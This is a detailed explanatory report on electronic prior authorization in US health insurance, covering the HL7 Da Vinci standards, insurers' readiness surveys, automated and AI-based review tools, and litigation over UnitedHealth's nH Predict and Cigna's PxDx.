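HL7 also requires the reply to be as accurate as what the insurer would tell the doctor by phone or on its website. The insurer must keep a record of the reply and consider it when the bill arrives. But the insurer's contracts and regulations determine whether the reply binds the insurer, and a technical guide cannot change them.

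### The insurer asks for evidence (DTR)

The EHR, or an app that runs inside it, now asks the insurer for the questionnaire. Under HL7's *Da Vinci* guide to DTR, the insurer sends the questions, the permitted answers and instructions for finding the answers in the patient's record. The instructions are written in Clinical Quality Language (CQL), a programming language for searching and calculating with health data. The insurer may also fill in some answers from data it already holds, such as past claims. If the EHR has data on the same point, those data replace the insurer's.

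Here is a simplified question for the back scan. A real one would contain more technical detail.

```
{
  "linkId": "therapy-weeks",
  "text": "Weeks of physical therapy for the current back pain",
  "type": "integer",
  "required": true,
  "initialExpression": "LumbarMRI.WeeksOfTherapy"
}
```

The last line points to the logic that fills in the answer:

```
define TherapyDates:
  [Procedure: "Physical therapy for back pain"] visit
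    where visit.status = 'completed'
      and date from start of visit.performed >= Today() - 6 months
    return date from start of visit.performed

define WeeksOfTherapy:
  weeks between Min(TherapyDates) and Max(TherapyDates)
```

The first part searches the record for therapy visits completed in the past six months and lists their dates. The second part counts the weeks between the earliest and the latest. If the patient's first visit was on March 2 and her last on April 20, the software enters 7. If it finds no visits, it leaves the answer blank for a person to complete.

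The insurer writes this logic, and the doctor's software runs it. Even in these few lines, the insurer has decided what counts as evidence. Two visits seven weeks apart produce the same answer as fourteen visits over the same period, and the search leaves out medication and exercises at home, which many doctors would also call conservative management. The question collects a number without testing it against the six-week condition, which the insurer can apply later on its own computers.

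HL7 offers insurers two kinds of questionnaire. A standard questionnaire arrives complete, so the doctor's software has every possible question and the logic connecting them. The insurer sees no answers until someone submits them. An adaptive questionnaire arrives a few questions at a time, and the insurer's system chooses the next ones based on the answers so far. The rules for choosing questions stay on the insurer's computers, and the insurer receives answers as the clinician works through the questionnaire.

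Some insurers license their decision logic from other companies, which may not want it published. HL7 suggests using adaptive questionnaires to conceal such logic, though the insurer must still disclose the wording and permitted answers of each question it asks. Speed matters more with these questionnaires because the clinician has to wait between questions. HL7 expects the first set of questions to arrive within five seconds and each later set within one second, at least 90% of the time.

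An adaptive questionnaire can also end in an approval. If the insurer's system determines that the answers meet its requirements, the final question is whether the user wants an authorization number. If the clinician receives a number without requesting one, they can later mark it as invalid, for instance because the insurer relied on incorrect information.

For most requests, a clinician or staff member at the doctor's office then has to step in to answer whatever the software could not, and can correct what it filled in. The software labels each answer with its source (the insurer's data, the EHR or a person) and shows whether someone changed an automatic answer. HL7 asks insurers to separate clinical questions from administrative ones, or to put the clinical ones first, so that the doctor can leave the rest to staff. With a standard questionnaire, a person must mark the form complete.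 The software has to let that person review the automatic answers, but HL7 does not require anyone to read them.

### The request goes in and an answer comes back (PAS)

The EHR combines the completed questionnaire with the order, the patient's coverage and any supporting records, and sends them to the insurer as one package. The doctor's office must be able to review the package first and remove anything it should not send, though the office can turn this review off. Where the older X12 format is still in use, an intermediary translates the package on its way to the insurer and the answer on its way back.

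HL7's *Da Vinci Prior Authorization Support (PAS) FHIR IG* recommends that the answer appear within 15 seconds of the user sending the request. It treats everything that happens after the package reaches the insurer's address as "a black box", which may include the insurer, a company it has hired to review requests and several intermediaries. The guide defines what goes in, what comes out and how quickly, but lets the insurer decide how to evaluate the request.

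The insurer can approve the scan, deny it or pend the request. It can also approve something different from what the doctor asked for. In HL7's examples, an insurer approves three counseling sessions when the doctor requested five, or authorizes a service from a different provider. The back-pain patient's insurer might approve her MRI at an independent imaging center instead of the hospital her doctor named. Some insurers used to report such a change as a denial plus a new approval, while others reported it as a modification. HL7 now requires insurers to label it "modified" so that software can recognize it.

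The guide's 15-second limit covers only the first reply, so an insurer can meet it by replying "pended." The insurer then has until the legal deadline to decide, normally seven days for a standard Medicare Advantage request. Meanwhile, the EHR subscribes to notices about the request, and the imaging center's system can follow it too. The doctor's office can add information, change the request or cancel it. If the insurer asks for more evidence, its message can open another questionnaire in the EHR.

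### When the evidence is in free text

The logic in the example searches for therapy visits stored in the EHR as coded data. Suppose the patient saw a physical therapist outside her doctor's organization, and the EHR mentions it only in the doctor's notes, as "Seven weeks of PT, no relief." The search finds no visits and leaves the answer blank, although a person reading the notes would know what to enter.

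An answer may also be blank because the EHR withheld sensitive data from the search. HL7 warns questionnaire designers that missing data may be restricted rather than nonexistent. An insurer whose system read a blank as "no therapy" would make a mistake that could be corrected from the patient's record.

Someone at the doctor's office can read the note and type in 7. Or the insurer can ask for an attestation, a statement by the provider that something is true, such as "The patient has completed at least six weeks of conservative treatment." HL7 recommends that insurers accept an attestation wherever it is enough for their purposes. An attestation is quick for the doctor and easy for software to process, and the note can stay in the doctor's system. But the insurer decides whether an attestation is enough, and an insurer that suspects doctors of exaggerating will want to see the note.

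The office can then attach the note to the request. According to HL7, insurers typically hold requests that depend on progress notes, therapy notes or diagnostic reports, and decide them after a manual review. A patient might therefore get an answer in seconds if her therapist works in the same hospital as her doctor, but wait several days if the therapist works elsewhere.

Many back scans are likely to raise this problem. Cohere Health's *Magnetic Resonance Imaging (MRI), Spine (Cervical, Thoracic, and Lumbar)* (2025) requires a recent, detailed history, a physical examination related to the symptoms, relevant lab results, prior imaging and details of previous treatment. Lab results are usually coded, but doctors tend to write histories and examination findings as prose.

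Hospitals and review companies disagree about whether insurers should rely on questionnaires or documents. The 2026 proposed rule would adopt another HL7 guide, Clinical Data Exchange (CDex), for sending attachments. In its comments, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) supported the adoption but wanted CMS to make DTR questionnaires the standard method and reserve attachments for limited, well-defined cases. It argued that hospitals can see from a questionnaire exactly what the insurer wants, complete it once and reuse the answers. It feared that some insurers would request documents when a few questions would do, which would bring back today's paperwork in a new format. Hospitals would also have to train staff for both methods if insurers chose different ones.

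HL7's *Da Vinci Clinical Data Exchange (CDex)* directs insurers to use PAS to ask for more information when the original request came through PAS, and CDex when the provider used another channel. This rule determines which messages to send, but not when an insurer should accept answers and when it should ask for documents.

In *DTR workflows that work*, Cohere Health argues that clinical questionnaires introduce errors into a patient's record, where people later treat them as fact, and that these errors can follow the patient for life. One of its examples is spinal fusion, before which the literature recommends six weeks without nicotine. Cohere says it audited its own questionnaires, then moved away from them wherever possible. It sells insurers an alternative, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with questionnaires.

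Even so, the objection has some force. A busy staff member who knows that the insurer wants six weeks has a reason to enter 6 when the notes are vague, and the insurer cannot check that number without seeing the notes. The objection is much weaker when software has copied the answer from coded visits, because nobody typed it. The dispute therefore mostly concerns facts that exist only in prose. Questionnaires make such facts quick to process but hard to verify. Documents make them easier to verify, but processing is slower because a person or software has to read them.

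### Where the insurer's own policy enters

The three guides standardize the messages, and the insurer supplies much of what the messages contain. Its policy enters at each step.

| Step | What the insurer decides | Where its rules run | What the doctor's side can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRD | Which services are on the list that needs approval | On the insurer's computers | The result for this order |
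| DTR | Which questions to ask, which answers to allow, where the logic searches and whether an attestation is enough | In the doctor's software for a standard questionnaire; partly on the insurer's computers for an adaptive one | All the questions and their logic in a standard questionnaire; only the questions asked in an adaptive one |
| PAS | Which criteria to apply, how to apply them and whether a person reviews the case | On the insurer's computers or those of a company it hires | The outcome, with a reason if it is a denial |

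The back-pain patient's insurer could rewrite the CQL to count visits instead of weeks without changing the format of any message. AHA warned CMS that an insurer could follow all three guides fully and still apply criteria that are overly complex or clinically inappropriate.

Standard questionnaires make part of this policy easier to examine. A hospital that receives the complete logic from several insurers can compare what each accepts as evidence of physical therapy, which is difficult when the requirements are in PDFs or known only to a reviewer. But the questionnaire does not have to include the rule that separates an approval from a denial, and insurers that prefer to reveal less can choose adaptive questionnaires.

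### How often do doctors get an answer in real time?

HL7 reports that "the overwhelming majority" of real-time responses are currently pended, or left undecided, largely because the insurer needs more documentation. HL7 expects DTR to reduce pending by sending the documentation with the request. Insurers that lead the industry in automation have told HL7 that real-time responses are possible for up to 80% of prior authorizations. That estimate comes from companies that have invested in automation, and it counts responses of any kind, not only approvals.

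Relatively few requests travelled electronically from end to end before the new APIs. HL7 cites a 2022 survey by CAQH, an industry organization, in which about 28% of prior authorizations were fully automated using the X12 format. Few EHR makers had adopted that format, and HL7 hopes that more will adopt FHIR, which most of their products already support.

Trials of the new exchange are under way. TechTarget has covered health systems testing real-time authorization through Epic, a large EHR company, and a single hub for electronic requests in Delaware. In *Prior authorization in the real world*, Hughes (2026) interviewed Epic vice president Ryan Bohochik about the industry's progress and described the move away from the old system as slow but sure.

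A response time from such a trial means little by itself, because a reply of "pended" can arrive as quickly as an approval. The share of requests that receive a final decision before the patient leaves is more useful, but it depends heavily on which services the insurer includes. That share will be much higher in a trial limited to scans that the insurer nearly always approves than in one that includes spinal surgery.

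The current version of the PAS guide also has no place for certain details that the X12 format carries about ambulance transport, home oxygen, home health care and dental services. HL7 acknowledges that some prior authorizations may never move to the new system because they are too complex.

### How many insurers are ready?

WEDI has surveyed the industry four times about its preparations for the 2024 rule. The surveys are voluntary, and the number of responses fell from the first survey through the third.

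| Survey | Responses | Insurers | Providers | Insurers that had not started on the APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | 243 | 109 | 52 | 43% |
| October 2025 | 177 | 85 | 25 | 33% |
| February 2026 | 86 | About 45 | About 4 | 10% |
| Results published November 2026 | Not stated by Heath | Not stated by Heath | Not stated by Heath | 17% |

The 2025 figures come from WEDI's *CMS Interoperability and Prior Authorization Surveys*, and the February figures come from a press release, WEDI (2026). In the release, WEDI's director says that 43% of insurers had not begun in October 2025. This appears to be an error, because WEDI's results show 33% for October and 43% for the previous survey.

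The share of insurers that had not started rose from 10% in February to 17% in November. Insurers are unlikely to have undone their work, so different organizations probably answered. The February figure represents only four or five insurers, so a few different respondents could have produced the whole change. The February results for providers are even less reliable. WEDI reported that 33% had not started and 67% were unsure, which is what three respondents would produce.

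By November, according to Heath, nearly two thirds of insurers were at least halfway to being ready, including the one in ten insurers that were completely ready. The samples are small, but insurers have clearly made progress since early 2025. Because the surveys count responses rather than patients, they do not show how many people belong to plans that will be ready on January 1.

The obstacles insurers report are consistent with how the guides work. In October 2025 the most common was "digitizing prior authorization policies", and in February 2026 it came second, behind outside contractors' trouble connecting with different systems. To offer the questionnaire for the back scan, an insurer has to turn a written policy into questions and CQL, then do the same for every other service on its list. If a contractor reviews the insurer's imaging requests, the contractor's computers also have to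 join the exchange.

In November 2025, 62% of insurers said the project had cost more than they expected, and none said it had cost less. The share expecting to spend over $5 million rose from 15% in October 2025 to 25% in February 2026.

Doctors and hospitals are no further ahead than insurers. Heath reports that by November fewer than a tenth of providers had fully implemented the APIs, a fifth had not started and 7% did not plan to. The exchange needs both sides, so if readiness among insurers and providers were unrelated, both would have finished in fewer than one in a hundred insurer-provider pairs. The share of requests that could be sent this way may be quite different, because large organizations account for many more requests than small ones.

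Just over half of all respondents in February supported introducing the three guides in stages, and a third favored starting with CRD, then DTR, then PAS. That order would have some benefit even if the later stages were delayed, because a doctor who learns at once that a scan needs no approval does not have to submit a request.

### Testing before the deadline

ONC and CMS announced testing events in November 2026 and will provide a virtual space for them where participants can look for gaps in their software. Vaidya reported the plan on November 13, leaving about seven weeks to find and fix any gaps before January 1.

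An organization can check the format of its messages on its own, but other problems appear only when two organizations connect. HL7 notes that the first connection between an EHR and an insurer usually involves some manual work, because the two sides must exchange security credentials and establish that they can trust each other with patient data. A hospital must do this for each insurer it deals with unless they all belong to a shared network. The hospital may then discover that its clinical code for an MRI matches nothing on the insurer's list, or that a questionnaire searches for therapy visits in a part of the record where the hospital does not store them.

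CMS encourages but does not require insurers to test whether their APIs conform to the guides. AHA has asked CMS to make these tests mandatory and the results public. It also wants evidence that the APIs are usable in practice, since an insurer could send replies that satisfy a guide and still direct the doctor to its website to finish the request. AHA also asked CMS to tell providers what to do when an electronic request fails partway through. Without instructions, a hospital that loses its connection after the questionnaire may have to re-enter its answers in the insurer's portal or fax them.

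## How do automated systems decide whether care is medically necessary?

The HL7 guides leave the review of a request to the insurer. Some insurers have nurses and doctors read every request. Others start with software, which ranges from programs that compare two billing codes to language models that read the patient's chart. According to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report on Medicare Advantage from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, insurers consistently say that these systems can only approve care and that a doctor makes any final denial for lack of medical necessity. But the software can still affect the number of denials, because it selects which requests reviewers see and often which evidence they look at first.

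### Four kinds of software

| Kind of software | What goes in | What comes out | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code matching | The codes for the service and the diagnosis | A match or a mismatch | Writes the list of acceptable pairs and may review mismatches |
| Decision tree | Coded facts and questionnaire answers | Criteria met, or not shown to be met | Turns written criteria into rules and reviews requests that do not pass |
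| Predictive model | Details of the request and patient, compared with past cases | A probability of approval, or an expected length of stay | Sets the threshold for approval and judges whether the patient fits the prediction |
| Language model | Notes, letters and reports in ordinary prose | A summary, or a finding on each criterion with the supporting passage | Checks the findings against the record and decides |

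A code-matching program checks the patient's diagnosis code against a list of the diagnoses that justify each service. The patient with back pain would pass if the insurer's list for a lumbar MRI included low back pain. The program uses no other information about her, so it cannot distinguish a patient who has had seven weeks of physical therapy from one who has had none. It would also check the wrong diagnosis if her doctor suspected a spinal infection but the office entered the general code for back pain.

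A decision tree applies more of the clinical criteria, which the insurer writes itself or licenses from a company such as MCG or InterQual. A simplified tree for the back scan might look like this:

```
if cancer or infection is suspected:                     approve
else if past spine surgery and new or worse symptoms:    approve
else if 6+ weeks of treatment and pain persists:         approve
else:                                                    send to a nurse
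```

Anyone can trace how this tree reached its answer. No branch ends in a denial, although an insurer could add one by changing the last line. The tree fails when a fact is missing from the coded data, or when a patient has a good reason for the scan that the rules leave out. It also applies every condition as written, even a badly chosen one.

To build a predictive model, developers use a program to find which combinations of diagnosis, age, service and hospital were associated with approval in thousands of past requests. For a new request, the model might estimate a 96% chance that a reviewer would approve it. The insurer sets a threshold, and the system approves every request that scores above it. Other models use the stays of similar patients to predict a quantity, such as how many days a patient will need in a nursing facility.

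A model of this kind predicts what reviewers would do, which may differ from what they should do. The Senate subcommittee cites a federal inspection of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019. The inspection found that 13% should have been approved. A model that reproduced such decisions perfectly would reproduce the errors too. In a presentation to insurance commissioners, the research organization NORC (2024) raised the related risk of biased training data. Past decisions also go out of date when the rules change, as Medicare Advantage's did in 2024. Predicted lengths of stay are also limited because they describe a group. If similar patients stayed 17 days on average, some of them needed longer.

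Language models can process the sentence that the questionnaire in the back-pain example could not, "Seven weeks of PT, no relief." The insurer supplies the notes and the criteria, and the model lists which criteria the notes support and where. It may misinterpret a note, overlook contrary evidence, or include something that is not in the record. The reviewer is supposed to catch these errors, but will miss any omissions if they read only the passages the model selected.

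UnitedHealthcare approved an earlier tool with a similar purpose, called Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, in 2021. It pointed reviewers to evidence in a patient's file and shortened each review by six to ten minutes in testing. Company meeting minutes obtained by the Senate subcommittee described the tool as "never a valid source to justify approval or denial". When members of the approving committee asked about bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse had to verify the evidence.

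### Approving the clear cases and sending the rest to staff

Insurers often combine these tools. CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, told the Senate subcommittee about two tools it used for post-acute care, meaning care in a nursing facility, rehabilitation hospital or similar setting after a hospital stay. A rules engine approved requests that met defined criteria, a predictive model approved requests that staff would probably approve, based on past experience, and staff handled the rest.

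*CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on health care administration, includes a simulation of staff review. A nurse compares the request with the clinical criteria and can approve it, hold it for more information or pass it to a physician, but cannot deny it. The physician may call the doctor who made the request before deciding.

Suppose an insurer receives 100 requests. Software approves 60 of them, and reviewers deny 30% of the other 40, which is 12 requests. The insurer has denied 12% of all requests:

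overall denial rate = (1 − share approved automatically) × share of reviewed requests denied = 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12

The insurer could truthfully report that its software denied no one, that the insurer as a whole denied 12% of requests, or that its reviewers denied 30% of the requests they saw. If reviewers had previously read all 100 requests and denied the same 12, their denial rate would have risen from 12% to 30% because the easy cases no longer reached them, and nothing would have changed for patients. The 30% therefore does not show that reviewers have become stricter.

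If the insurer raised the threshold so that software approved only 50 requests, ten more would go to reviewers. These are fairly clear cases, so reviewers might deny only one, which would raise the overall denial rate to 13%. If reviewers treated them like the other 40 and denied three, the rate would be 15%. The rate would rise even though no doctor had changed a clinical criterion and a doctor had signed every denial. Patients among the ten whose requests were approved would also wait longer for the same answer.

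The share of requests that software approves varies greatly with the type of care. A 2022 CVS document put it at 76% for procedures and similar services in Medicare Advantage, but 11% for decisions on facility admissions and lengths of stay. Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025) reports that insurers told state regulators they aimed to raise the share of requests with complete files approved in real time from about 20% to 80% in 2027.

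### How thresholds and recommendations affect denials

CVS had financial reasons to automate some approvals and not others. In 2019 it tested a predictive model for inpatient admissions at two settings. "Maximize savings" approved requests only where CVS expected to save more on reviewers' time than it would lose by paying for care that a reviewer would have denied. "Maximize auto-approvals" kept approving requests until the two amounts were equal.

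| Setting | "Mistake" approvals | Projected result for Medicare Advantage requests |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize savings | 1.5% | Net saving of about $3.6 million |
| Maximize auto-approvals | 2.1% | Net loss of more than $400,000 |

CVS defined a "mistake" as an approval that its own staff thought should have been a denial, so the measure did not count patients whom its staff wrongly turned down. At the savings setting, the mistake rate was 0.5% for acute hospital admissions and 5.2% for post-acute care. CVS staff later suggested automatically approving 12.2% of all Medicare Advantage admissions but only 2.0% of post-acute ones. CVS told the Senate subcommittee that it did not use these models to decide admissions during the period under investigation. It introduced one in May 2023, for skilled nursing facilities only.

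Automatically approving a request saves the insurer money when a review costs more than the price of the care multiplied by the chance that a reviewer would deny it. In 2022 CVS estimated that automating 174,000 inpatient reviews would save at most $13.3 million, or about $76 each. If a review costs $76, automatically approving a $500 scan saves money when the chance of denial is below about 15%. For a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which cost traditional Medicare an average of $14,650 in 2022, the limit is about 0.5%. An insurer that followed this formula would automatically approve a scan that reviewers deny 10% of the time but require review of a nursing facility request that they deny 1% of the time, solely because the stay costs more.

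In the same 2022 presentation, CVS estimated that 225,000 denials of inpatient claims had saved it $2.5 billion across all its lines of business. That is nearly 200 times the maximum it expected to save by automating approvals.

In 2021, UnitedHealthcare considered a model that sorted requests into "auto approved" and "force pended", with staff required to review the second group. Its factors included how often the company currently denied the service, the potential for fraud or waste, and how much the company would save by not using a human reviewer. Using the current denial rate may keep a high rate high, because requests for a frequently denied service go to reviewers more often, which creates more opportunities to deny them.

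Initial testing of this model produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate". According to the minutes, the increase came from evidence against the treatment that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the model helped to correct some mistaken approvals. The Senate subcommittee was more suspicious because the company tentatively approved the model shortly before its denials of post-acute care rose sharply. The subcommittee acknowledged in its report that clinicians still made the denials, though they denied care more often when they used the technology.

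A recommendation can have a similar effect if the reviewer sees it before deciding. CVS said its reviewers could see its automated tools' results but that it did not direct them to read or rely on those results. The Senate subcommittee worried that nurses and doctors might feel pressure to "rubber-stamp" software's recommendations, even when the software can only approve, and urged CMS to guard against this. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives some reason for concern, though it studied physicians rather than insurance reviewers. As its title indicates, a language model can make doctors more accurate overall but also lead them to rely on it when they should not.

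Managers can add to the pressure on doctors to deny requests. In January 2022 a CVS employee proposed reducing the share of requests sent to doctors. The Senate subcommittee read the manager's emailed reply as linking the proposal's success to how often doctors denied the requests they received. If a company regards a referral as unnecessary whenever the doctor approves the care, the doctor has a reason to look for grounds to deny it.

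### How many insurers use AI?

The broadest count comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators. Sixteen states surveyed 93 health insurers between late 2024 and January 2025, and 84% said they used AI or machine learning (NAIC, 2025). That figure includes uses such as fraud detection and online sales. In *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, Humphreys (2025), who led the regulators' work on the survey, ranked prior authorization last of ten areas by how extensively insurers had AI in production.

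NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* gives more detail on the 76 insurers that sell major medical coverage to individuals:

| Use of AI in prior authorization | Using, planning or exploring | In production |
|---|---|---|
| Determining whether a service needs approval | 26 | 7 |
| Reviewing requests for approval | 52 | 29 |
| Reviewing requests for denial | 9 | 4 |
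| Other functions | 20 | 9 |

These counts are approximate. Elsewhere in the survey, only 18 insurers said they had AI in production for prior authorization, which is hard to reconcile with the 29 in the table. The four that used AI to review requests for denial may have used it to flag cases for a person to review. One insurer said its model either approved a request or sent it for normal human review. Others used AI to enter data from requests, to check whether medical records were complete, or to scan records for evidence that a patient met the criteria.

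NAIC also asked insurers what share of their algorithms ran without human intervention. Of 84 insurers, 54 answered zero and two answered 75%. The question covered every part of the business, so those two may have automated their marketing rather than their medical reviews. One respondent called the question "a very poorly worded inquiry" and asked whether it included the spelling checker in Outlook.

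Of the 84 insurers, 63 said they check their systems' results for bias. One monitors how long its staff take to make decisions, to detect those who accept an AI tool's information without thinking about it.

The survey leaves out much of the automation described above. NAIC excluded scorecards that apply fixed rules, so an insurer could approve thousands of requests with a simple decision tree and still report no AI. The survey also did not cover Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, self-funded plans or traditional Medicare, which has hired AI companies to review requests in a trial. Insurers answered almost two years ago and may have adopted more AI since.

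### How accurate are language models at this work?

Researchers have tested language models on the doctor's side of the process. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) had three commercial models write letters asking insurers to approve care in 45 scenarios that physicians had checked. All three averaged above 97% on a scoring guide, and the researchers detected no invented clinical facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 11.98 points out of 12. It beat GPT-4o mainly by better anticipating the insurer's grounds for denial in step therapy cases. The letters were weaker on administrative details, and the researchers identified six categories of content that would have to come from other data sources.

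These scores show that a model can make the case for a treatment, but they do not show how often a model would wrongly reject one, because every letter supported approval. This ability could even make the insurer's task harder. If a doctor's software writes a letter to fit the insurer's criteria, a model that reads only the letter will find that the patient meets them. It would need the original notes to check whether the patient does.

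*CHI-Bench* comes closer to testing the decision itself, because it simulates both the clinic and the insurer. On the clinic's side, an AI agent takes a request through eight phases, until it obtains an authorization number or runs out of appeals. The insurer's side has six stages, including reviews by a nurse and a physician. The agent has to use the same documents and messages throughout, so an early misreading can carry through to later stages. A test with one question about one record would not detect how one error affects later steps.

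Even a good test of decisions can mislead if it reports only overall accuracy. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests deserve approval and 100 do not. A system that approved everything would be 90% accurate. A better system that is right 95% of the time on both groups would wrongly approve 5 requests, correctly reject 95 and wrongly reject 45. Nearly a third of its 140 rejections would be mistakes. Those 45 patients would wait longer than necessary if careful reviewers checked the rejections, and would be denied care they should have received if the insurer treated the system's output as final.

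Someone also has to decide which requests deserve approval. If researchers grade a model against an insurer's past decisions, it scores higher for repeating the insurer's mistakes than for avoiding them. A panel of independent doctors would be a better standard, though doctors also disagree. In 2020 Humana asked seven of its reviewers to judge one request for a long-term acute care hospital, which treats seriously ill patients for extended periods. Four voted to deny it and three to approve it.

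### nH Predict and care after the hospital

nH Predict is a predictive tool from naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care for insurers. UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum bought naviHealth in 2020. The tool compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate what care they will need. The Senate subcommittee published a naviHealth document about a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility in June 2019, which projected a need for 16.6 days of care. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day. The timing suggests that the projection influenced the decision, but a single case cannot establish how closely staff usually followed it.

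The subcommittee also obtained figures that insurers do not have to publish. These show that UnitedHealthcare's initial denials of Medicare Advantage requests rose steeply for post-acute care but barely overall.

| Share of requests UnitedHealthcare initially denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | – | – | 12.6% |
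| All types of care | 7.3% | – | – | 7.6% |

UnitedHealthcare put naviHealth in charge of managing this care in 2021, and 2022 was the first full year. A company presentation from January 2022 described a naviHealth coordinator completing nH Predict while the patient was still in the hospital, "to determine optimal" placement afterwards. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the tool made admission decisions.

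That reply matters because the table covers requests to enter a facility, while the best-documented use of nH Predict is to estimate how long a patient should stay. The rise in denials coincided with naviHealth's arrival, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures. Software is not the only possible cause of such a rise. Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed those hospitals' high cost. Part of that increase reflects an unusually low rate during the pandemic, and the subcommittee had no evidence that predictive technology was responsible. It found the pattern of denials troubling whether software or people had caused it. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal and Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* reports that the two senators later wrote to Humana,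 UnitedHealthcare and CVS about two newer federal reports on denials.

The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment and cut off care patients needed. Optum denies this. It says nH Predict is a care-support tool and that qualified physicians decide on medical necessity under CMS guidance, according to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

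The court dismissed some of the claims in February 2025 (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*) because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let the plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had said in its plan documents that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). The court must therefore decide whether the company kept that promise, but it need not decide whether insurers in general may use such tools.

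On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of records, including documents about nH Predict, the performance reviews and pay of staff who worked on these cases, and materials from the company's internal AI review board. UnitedHealth had argued that records from before July 2019, when it says nH Predict came into use, were irrelevant. The judge disagreed, partly because older records would show how the company behaved before it had the tool. According to ArentFox Schiff, the judge read the Senate report as finding that denials more than doubled after UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The report dates naviHealth's management of this care from 2021. Both dates could be correct if the company used the tool first and gave naviHealth the larger role later, but anyone comparing denials before and after has to choose one.

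The latest rulings concern procedure. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until mid-September to submit expert evidence on whether the case should become a class action. UnitedHealth then asked to add a "filed-rate" defense, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would alter a price filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs objected that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. The magistrate judge allowed the change on September 1 and moved the plaintiffs' expert deadline to October 14, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). UnitedHealth filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days later. The judge's permission does not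 decide whether the defense is valid.

### PxDx and claims after treatment

Cigna uses PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", in claims review, which happens after the patient has received care, rather than in prior authorization. A denial at this stage can leave the patient with the bill.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that Cigna's doctors used the PxDx "algorithm" to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". If this is true, a doctor's approval of each denial gave patients little protection, because the doctor did not examine the case.

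In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied both that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that Cigna's decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated ERISA, the federal law on workplace benefits. A program that compares two codes is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense, though a much simpler one than nH Predict. Cigna had argued in its *Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that two of the plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx because Cigna had not used it to deny their claims.

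On March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd accepted that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, and he rejected some claims because they were filed too late, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna had supported its argument with a sworn statement from one of its doctors. A denial letter may not reveal which process an insurer used, so a patient may have to sue before finding out whether software was involved.

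According to Cigna, the judge dismissed every plaintiff's claim under the part of ERISA that lets patients recover unpaid benefits. Three plaintiffs kept their claims under a separate ERISA provision that allows other remedies, and under California's unfair competition law. In *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, the benefits consultancy NFP advised employers to consider whether AI-based services could expose them to liability too. The suit was still pending in August 2026, when both sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

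## How free are insurers to choose the clinical criteria?

PxDx and the decision tree for the back scan both apply conditions that someone wrote beforehand. An insurer's freedom to choose those conditions depends mainly on the patient's coverage. A Medicare Advantage insurer must start from traditional Medicare's rules and may add criteria only where those rules leave a gap. Employers with self-funded plans can largely set their own standards, and many adopt the one their administrator already uses.

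### Where criteria come from

Federal statutes and regulations set Medicare's conditions for some care, such as nursing facility stays. CMS also issues national coverage determinations, which establish whether Medicare covers a particular item or service and for which patients. Where CMS has not ruled, the regional contractors that process Medicare claims can write local coverage determinations, so the criteria for a treatment may differ between states. Many services have no determination of either kind.

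Medical specialty societies publish guidelines on which treatments usually help. They write for doctors and seldom address what an insurer should pay for. MCG and InterQual are commercial sets of detailed checklists, based on guidelines and research, that insurers and hospitals license. Optum, a sister company of UnitedHealthcare, acquired InterQual when it bought Change Healthcare in 2022, so it sells criteria to UnitedHealthcare's competitors.

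Insurers also write their own medical policies, often for new or expensive services. In late 2025 UnitedHealthcare announced that it would stop covering remote monitoring of vital signs for type 2 diabetes and most high blood pressure but would still cover it for heart failure, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealth Group in the headlines*. UnitedHealthcare called monitoring for the excluded conditions "unproven and not medically necessary". A doctor who disagreed about diabetes would be disputing the insurer's reading of the research, whatever the patient's records showed.

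### The inspector general's 2022 study

CMS had long told Medicare Advantage insurers that their criteria could not be "more restrictive" than traditional Medicare's, but it had not clearly defined the phrase. The Office of Inspector General (OIG), HHS's watchdog, checked how insurers were behaving by drawing a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials issued by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed the case files, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them.

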